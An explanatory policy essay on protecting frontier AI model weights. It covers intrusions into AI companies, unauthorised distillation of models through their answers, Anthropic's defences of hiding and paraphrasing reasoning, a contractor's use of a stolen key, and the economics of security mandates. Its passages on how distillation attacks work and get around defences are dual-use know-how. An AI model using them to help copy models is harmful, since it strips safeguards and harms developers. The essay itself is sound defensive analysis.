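All this is inferred from the thief's incentives. The public evidence shows only that people have broken into AI companies and that weights have leaked. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that in 2023 a hacker with no known links to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Neither source describes a thief who had access to weights and waited. ynet notes that the Financial Times report did not say Chinese hackers had stolen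 either company's models.

That silence is weak evidence of safety, because states could have copied models unnoticed or could be waiting. The 2023 intruder took something other than weights, which suggests that hidden access can benefit attackers while they wait. RAND warns that algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to build better models, are harder to protect than weights because they are spread among many people and documents.

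### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can acquire some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, a developer sends one model many questions and trains another on the answers. Companies routinely do this to make smaller versions of their own models. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) warns that a model distilled without permission may gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. CNAS (2026) lists unauthorised distillation, industrial espionage and closing the gap in computing power as ways to catch up with the leading companies.

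American officials have called distillation stealing. In September 2026 Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese companies it accuses of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). But nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability comes from distillation and how much from its developers' own work, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

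The controls that protect weights do little against distillation, in which an attacker trains a copy on the model's answers. Anthropic counts such an attack as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and really improves the copy at coding, cyberattacks or biology. If each transcript is 50 kilobytes, 10,000 of them total half a gigabyte, or 1/4,000 the size of a 2-terabyte model. The transcripts also leave the company as ordinary answers to paying customers.

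Anthropic's main defence is to show users less of the model's reasoning. Users see a summary instead of the model's full chain of thought, and in Fable 5 a smaller model also paraphrases much of the text the main model writes between tool calls. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on transcripts from real use. The defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and cyberattacks, but the results in biology were mixed. The test measured what a copier can learn from altered transcripts, not whether a determined copier could recover the hidden reasoning. Anthropic says the defences are not yet highly robust against deliberate attempts to get around them.

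These defences disadvantage honest users, who see less of how the model reached its answer. They may also push some attackers towards theft. According to rud.is's description of its August report, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as distillation defences and stricter customer checks close off other routes.

Timing is simpler for distillation than for theft. A copier with an account gains nothing by waiting to use it, because the company may ban it at any time and a better model will be open to new accounts anyway. The best time to start is the day of release, since the company can improve its defences within weeks but the copier keeps any transcripts already collected. Defences against distillation should therefore be ready at launch. A model that stays inside the company doesn't need them unless outsiders can reach it by other means. In April 2026, contractors used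 a stolen key to access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. The contractors obtained no weights, but thezvi considers distillation the most worrying use they could have made of their access.

### Slower research or a permanent loss

The strongest argument against protecting weights at the highest level is that it could slow the company's work. Rosen says companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see, all of which could slow model development. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that security strong enough to keep out state attackers would slow research a lot, including safety research. A company that cannot easily study its own models may take longer to find out that they are dangerous.

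Even moderate measures take a lot of staff time and delay other work. In 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also took some researchers off training and paused most new features as part of this effort. How much protection is worthwhile depends on the model. RAND notes that a company should consider whether others can get similar abilities elsewhere, and there is little point in spending years protecting a model that an open-weight competitor will match in six months.

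The opposing argument is that a company can make up for slow research later but can never recover stolen weights. A company's incentives are also too weak, because others bear much of the harm. Suppose better security costs 300 a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 20 to 5 per cent. A theft would cost the company 1,000 and everyone else 9,000. The company won't buy the security, because it would save the company only an expected 150 a year, although it would save society as a whole 1,500.

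The case for a security mandate is strongest here. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies could do much more and should be required to. Arnold argues that fear of catastrophe and of Chinese dominance will not be enough to make companies protect their weights, and thinks that even mandatory transparency would leave them operating like ordinary technology firms. RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and healthcare industries enforce security standards, as possible models for AI.

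An industry-wide rule would also reduce the risk of theft more than one company acting alone. If two companies have equally valuable models and each has a 20 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 36 per cent. That chance falls to 24 per cent if one company cuts its own risk to 5 per cent, and to about 10 per cent if both do.

The companies answer that they cannot match a state's intelligence services alone. According to Protothema, Anthropic called protecting the most powerful models a matter of national security that requires government and industry to cooperate, and OpenAI said security was among its main priorities. Rosen partly agrees, saying the companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and the government's expertise. The think tank IFP warns that, without outside help, defenders may adopt new AI tools more slowly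 than attackers because they have to test and approve them first.

Government help and mandates can each lead a company to adopt security it would otherwise reject. In the example, help that cut the company's cost from 300 to 100 would make the security worth buying without a mandate. But sharing secret intelligence would do little to reduce the cost of slower research, which may be the larger part of the total. A mandate could overcome a company's reluctance to bear that cost, but it could not make a five-year building project finish in one year. If the government intends to require protection against states, it therefore has to say so, and start helping, years before it can enforce the rule.
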